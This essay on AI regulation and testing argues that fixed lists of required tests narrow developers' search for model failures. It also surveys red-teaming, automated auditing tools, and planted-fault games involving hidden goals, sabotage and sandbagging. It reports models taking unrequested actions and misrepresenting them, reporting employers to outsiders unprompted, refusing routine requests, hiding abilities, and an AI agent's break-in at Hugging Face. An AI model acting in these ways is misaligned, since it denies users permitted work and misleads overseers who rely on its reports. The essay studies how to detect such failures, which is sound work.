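Enforcing an open duty takes expert staff. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of studying where AI development was heading. Without expert staff, the AI Office can't easily tell whether a company has overlooked a risk or sensibly dismissed it.

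Officials should be able to compare providers' lists of risks, because the drafters assumed that the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If nine providers list emotional dependence and a tenth doesn't, officials can ask the tenth why. Under the Code, that provider must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and provide that information on request. Comparing the lists would expose a company that searched less thoroughly than its competitors, but not a risk that all ten had missed.

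### Unannounced tests

A regulator could instead name the possible subjects and keep secret which ones it will test. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with speed traps. Police can't watch a whole road. If they announce where they will be, drivers slow down only there. If they hide, drivers risk a fine on every stretch, so they slow down everywhere if that risk outweighs the benefit of speeding, and nowhere if it doesn't.

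Suppose an AI model has ten properties that might be faulty, and the regulator can test only three. Searching for and fixing faults in one property costs the company 1. If the company skips a property that the regulator tests, it fails and pays a penalty of *F*.

If the regulator announces its three tests, the company searches those three properties as long as *F* is more than 1. It ignores the other seven. If the regulator draws three at random, each property has a 30% chance of selection, so skipping one costs the company 0.3*F* on average. It searches a property only if:

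0.3*F* > 1, or *F* > 3.33

The properties are all alike in this example, so the company searches either all ten or none.

| Penalty for failing a test | Properties searched if tests are announced | Properties searched if tests are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |

Secrecy does better in the last row but worse in the middle one. A regulator that hides its tests without raising its penalties could end up with less searching than before. The penalties would have to be higher still if a property the company skipped might pass. If only half would fail, both thresholds double, to 2 and 6.67.

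Suppose a thorough search costs $400,000. A fine just above that would be enough if the regulator announced its tests. If it instead chose three of ten tests at random, the fine would have to exceed $1.33 million, more than New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly sales would easily be enough for a large developer. But neither law fines a company for failing a test, so legislators would first have to create that penalty.

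Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how hard it is to learn. Weak pupils do better when they know what the exam will cover, while stronger ones learn more when the requirements are vague. The leading AI developers resemble the strong pupils because they already have testers and tools. If a search costs such a company only 0.5, random tests work with any penalty above 1.67. Under the same rule, a newcomer with no testing team might check none of the ten properties, so announcing a few important tests would get it to check more.

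Secrecy becomes less effective as the number of possible failures grows. With 100 properties and three tests, the penalty would have to exceed 33. A regulator could run more tests or group the properties into broader subjects, but more tests take time and broader subjects are less precise. A random draw also covers only the properties in the pool, so if the regulator publishes the pool, a company can safely ignore everything outside it. If the regulator keeps the pool secret too, companies have to guess more widely, but they could reasonably object to being fined for failing a standard they had no way of knowing.

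The Code already has a weak form of unannounced testing. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. The evaluators can therefore ask questions the company didn't choose. But their access is tied to the systemic risks the company has identified, and a bad result brings bad publicity but no automatic fine.

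### Revising the list after incidents

Even a secret test covers only failures that someone has thought of, and users run into the others. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, as they do for medicines. American drug makers must report serious side effects, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The Food and Drug Administration can learn this way of side effects it did not specify in advance. A partnership of academics and regulators that began in 1998 investigated such cases and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed.

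An agency could use similar reports to revise a list of required AI tests. Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews or expiry dates for the reporting rules themselves. They point to California's law on data breaches, which legislators amended several times to cover more kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. If the required tests also had expiry dates, officials would have to decide whether each one was still useful. Dropping old tests matters too, because a test that every model passes still takes up staff time.

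Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only for severe, narrowly defined events and leave the rest voluntary. Otherwise an agency with few staff might miss the serious cases among thousands of minor ones. This is sensible, but it makes the required reports another closed list, and California's list did not cover the first big incident.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which would explain the decision. The EU's Code is broader, giving signatories five days to report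 a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt. But if Küsters is right that the Act's reporting duty doesn't apply to an unreleased prototype, EU law didn't cover the incident either.

Californian officials learned about the break-in anyway because it became public, and they responded fairly quickly. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Governor Newsom ordered a review in September, and the resulting recommendations include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

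Turning recommendations into law takes longer. Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, about 18 months after the break-in. Developers release several generations of models in that time. An agency with the power to change the list could act sooner, but the yearly review that SB 53 requires doesn't cover the law's list of dangers. In the EU, the Code's drafters suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

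Nobody outside government can yet judge how well California's reports work. According to the security vendor ObjectSecurity, the state must publish its first anonymised, aggregated yearly summaries in 2027. A test designer would learn very little from a count of incidents, because building a test requires knowing how the failure came about. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also predicts that the state's early choices, including how it sorts incident reports, will shape its handling of AI risks for years.

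Even when companies send incident reports honestly, the number of reports doesn't show how common the harm is among users. Suppose people report 100 harmful conversations with a chatbot that has 500 million users, and 20 with one that has 5 million. The second chatbot has fewer reports but 20 times as many per user. Gailmard and colleagues stress that officials can't interpret the reports without usage figures.

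Slow harms are a bigger problem. A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, but dependence on a chatbot grows gradually and has no single date. The EU's Code allows approximate dates and covers serious harm to mental health, so it could cover a user's breakdown if somebody connected the breakdown with the chatbot.

### Several regulators with different lists

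A company that sells one product everywhere has to satisfy every regulator. The RAV4's passenger side did well only in the type of crash that foreign testers staged on that side. A second regulator with a different test can therefore protect people whom the first one overlooked.

In the ten-property example, if three regulators each announced three tests with no overlap, the company would search nine properties at any penalty above 1. The regulators wouldn't need secrecy or large fines. If all three announced the same tests, the company would search only three properties.

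American states have mostly taken the second course. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which spares companies some paperwork but adds no new subjects. In the autumn of 2026, federal and Californian investigators were also both examining AI developers' cybersecurity practices, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Their focus is understandable after a hack, but it gives developers another reason to concentrate on cybersecurity.

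Nobody seems to have measured what happens when AI regulators test different things. The best evidence is the case of harmful manipulation, an unusual item that one regulator included on its list. That was enough to change what OpenAI and Anthropic promise.

The burden would fall mainly on developers, who would have to run nine searches instead of three. Small companies might struggle, and two regulators could make incompatible demands. States could reduce the burden by agreeing on common forms and deadlines and dividing up the subjects, with New York taking mental health, for example, and Illinois taking discrimination. The proposals in Congress to override state laws would prevent this division, unless the federal government divided the subjects among its own agencies.

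### Liability for whatever goes wrong

A company that expects to pay for any serious harm has a reason to look for whatever might cause it, whether or not the law requires a test for it. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, but California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The outcome will give other developers a better idea of what a failure they didn't test for can cost them.

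Legislators can weaken this incentive if they let a passed test count as a defence. Moses writes that an audit under California's SB 813, a law on voluntary AI audits, is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company. The effect will depend largely on how courts apply this. An audit of a model's hacking ability should carry some weight in a case about a hack but none in a case about medical advice. If judges treat any audit as proof that a company was careful in general, companies will have good reason to buy the narrowest one available.

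Liability can also discourage the reports that a revised list depends on. OpenAI had published an account of the break-in well before the state sued, and a company deciding whether to disclose its next incident may take that into account. Aviation addresses this problem by giving pilots who use the American safety reporting system some immunity from enforcement, including licence suspension. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. A narrower version would bar the report itself as evidence but let victims sue on other evidence, which would keep most of the pressure to prevent harm.

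Liability works badly for slow harms, with or without such protection, because the victims may need research that only the company could have done. Wagner found this problem with chemicals.

### Disclosing what nobody tested

A law could also make companies say what they didn't test. SB 53 comes close to this, but only for catastrophic risks. It requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. So a company that doesn't assess such a risk has to say so. The law requires no such statement about discrimination, emotional dependence or bad medical advice.

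A general duty to list untested subjects would add little work, since a company can admit to a gap without running a test. Researchers would learn where their own work was most useful, and customers would know what to check for themselves. A good result on a required test would also be less likely to give false reassurance, because it would appear next to the list of subjects the company had skipped.

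A company can list only the testing gaps it knows about, and it might publish a vague sentence about the limits of all testing instead, because a written admission could look bad in court. A standard form would make that harder. The Code's appendix already lists 14 capabilities and 10 tendencies that could create systemic risks, including discriminatory bias and unreliability. A regulator could require every developer to mark each of the 24 as tested or untested and give a reason. Because every company would answer the same questions, marking an item "untested" would be weaker evidence that a particular company had suspected a problem and ignored it. Officials could check items marked "tested" by asking for the results.

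No AI law seems to require a form like this yet, so we can only guess at its effect. Companies might tick all 24 boxes after running only shallow tests. A regulator would therefore have to inspect some of the results, though that is easier than judging whether a company has thought hard enough about unknown risks.

### Which rule suits which failure?

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone has thought of the failure, whether a good test for it exists, and how people would discover the harm.

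| Kind of failure | Example | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm with a sound test | Sycophancy | Closed list with announced tests |
| Many known variants, too many to test each time | Bias by age, religion, disability or dialect | Random selection with large penalties |
| Sudden and easy to trace | An agent that deletes a customer's data | Incident reports and liability |
| Slow and hard to trace | Emotional dependence | Open duty, with disclosure of untested areas |
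| Too severe to wait for a first incident, but without a reliable test | Loss of control | Open duty with open-ended testing, by more than one evaluator |

A closed list of required tests has advantages in the first row. Companies know what they have to do, officials can check that they did it, and customers can compare the results. Modest penalties are enough. IIHS announced exactly how it would crash cars, and drivers of the vehicles that did well in those tests were less likely to die.

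A law can require a test without narrowing the search only if the easiest way to pass the test is to remove the harm. Toyota couldn't get a good driver-side crash rating for the RAV4 without protecting the dummy in the driver's seat. A test made up of published questions about biological weapons would fail this standard, because a developer could train its model to refuse only those questions. A law can safely name the danger, but it should keep the questions secret.

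A subject can also move from one row to another. When the EU required developers to assess manipulation, no standard test existed, so requiring state-of-the-art methods made more sense than prescribing a particular test. If other researchers confirm that experiments like DeepMind's predict harm in real use, a regulator could prescribe one and require enough participants to detect a problem.

Closed lists are also the better starting point for companies that test very little. An open duty requires experienced staff who can imagine how a model might fail, and a developer without them will probably copy a short list from a competitor. A few announced tests would at least get it to hire testers and build tools.

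## How can developers and outside evaluators look beyond the required list?

To find failures that aren't on the required list, testers need a way to search without knowing what they will find. People can explore a model freely, and since 2025 developers have also had AI systems do much of the exploring. Both methods can find failures that fixed tests miss, but the results depend heavily on the instructions the searchers get.

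### Red-teaming without a set target

Red-teamers usually have a target, such as getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. In open-ended red-teaming, they spend time with the model without a set target and write down anything that surprises or worries them. They might plan a holiday with it, argue with it for three hours or let it tidy a folder of files.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results can vary considerably with who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model can use tools. So a team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or access.

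*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that red-teaming mainly aims for a full view of a system's "harm surface", and that red teams use detailed classifications of risks to organise their attacks. A classification stops a team from forgetting a known risk, but a team that works through one is still following a list, though a longer one than the law's. Testers could instead explore first, sort their findings afterwards, and look more closely at anything that doesn't fit a category.

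*Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public may also find failures that experts don't anticipate, for instance in other languages or cultures. This is plausible, since a tester who spoke African American English would probably have quickly noticed that the "detoxified" models of 2021 handled it badly.

Open-ended testing is easy to postpone because it has no pass mark and nobody outside the company is waiting for the result. A developer can guard against that by reserving a fixed share of testing time for it. Suppose a team reserves 80 of its 400 testing hours, and finds four serious failures in those 80 hours and eight in the other 320. The open-ended testing found failures at twice the rate, which gives the developer some reason to reserve more time at the next launch. But four failures could be luck, so the developer would need results from several launches to be sure. Nobody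 seems to have published a trial of this approach, so developers have to guess how much time to reserve.

The reserved hours are wasted if the findings can't delay a launch, as OpenAI's testers' doubts about GPT-4o failed to do.

### Automated searches

Anthropic released a free tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a short instruction, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and making up what any tools return. A "judge" model then scores each conversation for traits such as deception, so people can read the worst ones first.

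In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models, covering behaviour such as flattery, encouraging delusions and resisting shutdown. Some models tried to report their fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. A few did so even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions. Anthropic noticed by reading the conversations from that round that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

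People still have to think of the situations. Anthropic says it spends most of its time on new instructions brainstorming, drawing ideas from real incidents, other research and colleagues. Models also recognise many of the tests as tests. More realistic instructions and a filter for implausible details cut this recognition by a median of 47% in Claude models, but they also made the chances to misbehave so inconspicuous that some models missed them. A third version of Petri, from May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), has an add-on that can run tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use.

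Anthropic's Bloom lets a researcher specify a behaviour rather than a situation. The tool then generates situations and measures how often the behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on ten versions of Claude given secret instructions to act oddly. The tool distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. It didn't distinguish the tenth, which was told to promote itself, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much, a real fault that the test revealed.

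Gupta and colleagues built tests of four behaviours in only a few days. Before the launch, OpenAI might have used a tool like this to measure what made its testers uneasy about GPT-4o. Tests that are quick to build are also less likely to be displaced by required ones.

A program called SURF looks for the prompts that cause a given type of failure. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe how it works:

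1. A researcher describes the failure, for example wrongly contradicting the user.
2. SURF picks a few features at random, such as "is in Russian" or "is about cars", and a model writes prompts that have them.
3. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100.
4. SURF favours the features behind the worst answers and starts again, typically for up to 20 rounds of about 360 prompts.

The prompts SURF finds can be ordinary. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 of SURF's final prompts succeeded against GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, but only about one succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. These are the worst prompts from a long search, so the figures are weak evidence of how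 often users would encounter the problem.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, start from a principle the model should follow and search for ordinary kinds of request that lead the model to break it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the examples don't closely resemble it. The retraining method has worked in controlled settings so far, but nobody has yet compared it properly with the other methods.

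| Method | What a person has to supply | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Situations | Worrying behaviour in those situations |
| Bloom | A behaviour | How often it occurs, in situations Bloom invents |
| SURF | A type of failure | Prompts that cause it |
| Abstractive red-teaming | A principle | Kinds of request that break it |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | A fixed set of example prompts and answers | Hidden behaviours, whatever triggers them |

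Most of these tools need an AI judge to recognise a failure, which is harder when the judge hasn't been told what kind to expect. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested judges on ten kinds of manipulation, including emotional pressure and hidden advertising. Judges that did well when told which kind to look for became unreliable when they weren't told, and stronger models didn't close the gap.

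Rare failures make this worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is manipulative, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 manipulative ones and 4,995 harmless ones. Someone would have to read about 56 flagged answers to find each manipulative one.

### Planted faults

A real model has an unknown number of failures, so a search that finds 12 might have found nearly all of them or hardly any. Researchers therefore test search methods by training a fault into a model and checking whether people or AI agents who don't know what the fault is can find it.

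Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden goal. Human teams played first, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later had AI agents play it many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports those results and a separate test with ten planted behaviours. The table also includes two exercises from 2026. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, which used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which mixed two harmless models with three that sabotaged Anthropic's work.

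| Exercise | Searcher | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| Hidden goal | Many agents pooling their findings | 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours | A red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 found |
| AuditBench | An agent that could only chat with the model | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | The same agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Three saboteurs, two harmless models | An agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
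| Three saboteurs, two harmless models | An agent and a researcher | All 5 models classified correctly |

The AuditBench percentages come from lenient scoring, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A real auditor would have to check all ten. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. It helped a lot with models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, but hardly at all with the most resistant of those trained on example conversations. Real faults don't arise in exactly either of these ways, so the percentages don't carry over to real audits.

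AuditBench also suggests that narrow instructions can make an investigator miss failures outside their scope. When the agent could read the results of a Petri search, its overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%. Petri's standard instructions at the time were mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, while many of the planted behaviours had nothing to do with sabotage. The agent got better at spotting models that deferred too readily to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but much worse at spotting a planted behaviour related to animal welfare (37, down from 60). The agent could write only a fixed amount of text in each investigation, so this may be a small case of displacement, in which material about some failures drew it away from one it would have found by itself. This was only one AI agent, though, and a company facing the same limit could hire more people.

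Some faults appear only with particular users. Sheshadri and colleagues studied a model that gushed over the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, so ordinary chatting usually didn't reveal the fault. A tool got the model to write messages as if it were the user, and some of these mentioned a job at Anthropic. The agent discovered the pattern by sending those messages back to the model.

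In the sabotage exercise, the automated search produced about 2,100 conversations for each audit. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores missed two of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught them within two hours by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A regulator who received only the summary would have missed those two as well. But the researcher knew to look for sabotage, and these models weren't trying to hide it. Concealment makes the task much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a team looking for models that hid their abilities classified one of five correctly, and two of five once it could retrain them.

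### Estimating what nobody has found

Planting faults in a system before a search makes it possible to estimate roughly how many real faults the search missed. If a team finds seven of ten planted faults and 14 real ones, it has perhaps found 70% of the real ones. There would then be 20 real faults in total, with six still to find. This estimate of the missed faults is too low if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones.

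Two teams can make a similar estimate without planting anything. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Say team A finds 20 failures, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's failures. If it finds half of all failures, its 15 are half of the total:

estimated total = A's failures × B's failures ÷ shared failures = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

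Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 failures, so about five remain to be found. With numbers this small, the total could be anywhere from 25 to about 38 by chance.

The formula assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that team B is no more likely to find a failure that team A found than one that team A missed. Two teams working from the same legal list violate this assumption. Suppose the 30 failures all concern subjects on the list, and another 30 concern subjects that neither team tests. The teams would still find 20 and 15 failures, with 10 in common, so they couldn't tell from their results that the other 30 exist. The formula would still give a total of 30, leaving five to find, but there are really 60 failures and 35 left to find.

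A milder form of the same error occurs when some failures are easier to find, because both teams find those. Teams that divide the subjects between them make the opposite error. If A and B shared only two failures, the formula would give 150.

A developer could get a more useful figure by having the second team work without the legal list or the first team's results. If the second team finds 12 failures and the first team had found only three of them, the first team's search finds roughly a quarter of the failures that another team can find. The teams would need to agree on what counts as the same failure, since a label as broad as "gives bad advice" would match almost any failure.

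Sharing one list can limit AI models that search for failures, much as it limits human teams. Anthropic used auditor models from two companies in its second version of Petri, which gives some variety, but both worked from the same 181 instructions.

### Letting outsiders look

Outside researchers are less likely to overlook the same failures as a developer, but they have often risked penalties for their work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, so someone who got around a chatbot's safeguards to study them could lose their account or face legal action. The companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but few had done so almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

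In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the researcher Shayne Longpre says that people without connections to the top labs fear losing their accounts or their chance of a job there if they test the labs' models. Companies give explicit permission to test only through access programmes whose members they select. If a company mostly admits people who study what it already tests, this could narrow the search for failures as much as a legal list does.

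Legal protection for outside researchers has improved a little. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not bringing criminal hacking charges over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. But that policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing, and it's unclear whether testing a chatbot for flattery counts as security research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research, but it helps only with companies that choose to adopt it.

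Researchers also need more access than a chat window gives. The three most successful tools in AuditBench required such access, for example the ability to write the first words of the model's answer, but not a view of the model's inner workings. Developers could offer outsiders this extra access without handing over the model itself.

Payment also affects which failures people look for. Some companies pay outsiders for security flaws, while few strongly encourage research on other failures, so a freelance tester has good reason to look only for security flaws. Payments can therefore create the same problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described as laws do. A company could pay some testers by the hour, or offer a prize for the most serious failure that fits none of its categories. Evaluators who depend on a developer for their next contract may also hesitate to report an awkward finding the developer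 didn't ask for. Government institutes don't have that problem, though they have their own priorities. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, partly so that people would regard Petri's results as neutral.

Reports of flaws should ideally reach more than one company. SURF found unjustified refusals in models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so a researcher who reported one only to OpenAI would have left the other two companies to discover it themselves.

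### Does a record of extra failures create legal risk?

A company's lawyers may object to extra testing for the same reason chemical manufacturers avoided studying their products. The strength of the objection depends on whether anyone else could discover the failures.

Suppose staff suspect a failure that would cost the company $20 million if victims could prove it. Investigating and fixing it would cost $2 million, including the extra claims that people already harmed could win with the company's own records. Investigating saves money only if the chance that outsiders would prove the failure anyway is above 10%. That chance might be 3% if only the company can study the problem, so the company would save money by not investigating. If legally protected researchers can study it too, the chance might rise to 25%, which would make investigating the cheaper choice. Legal protection for outsiders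 can therefore encourage a company's own testers to search more widely.

A record is most damaging to a company when it shows that the company knew of a failure and did nothing. Before exploratory testing starts, managers can decide who must respond to each serious finding and by when. If they later choose not to act on a finding, they can record their reasons. Lawyers can sometimes keep results confidential by directing the research, but then other developers whose systems have the same failure won't learn about it.

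None of this helps much with harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence, because usually only the company has the long conversation histories needed to study them. The lawyers' objection remains strong for these harms, and a company probably won't look very hard for them unless the law requires it to.
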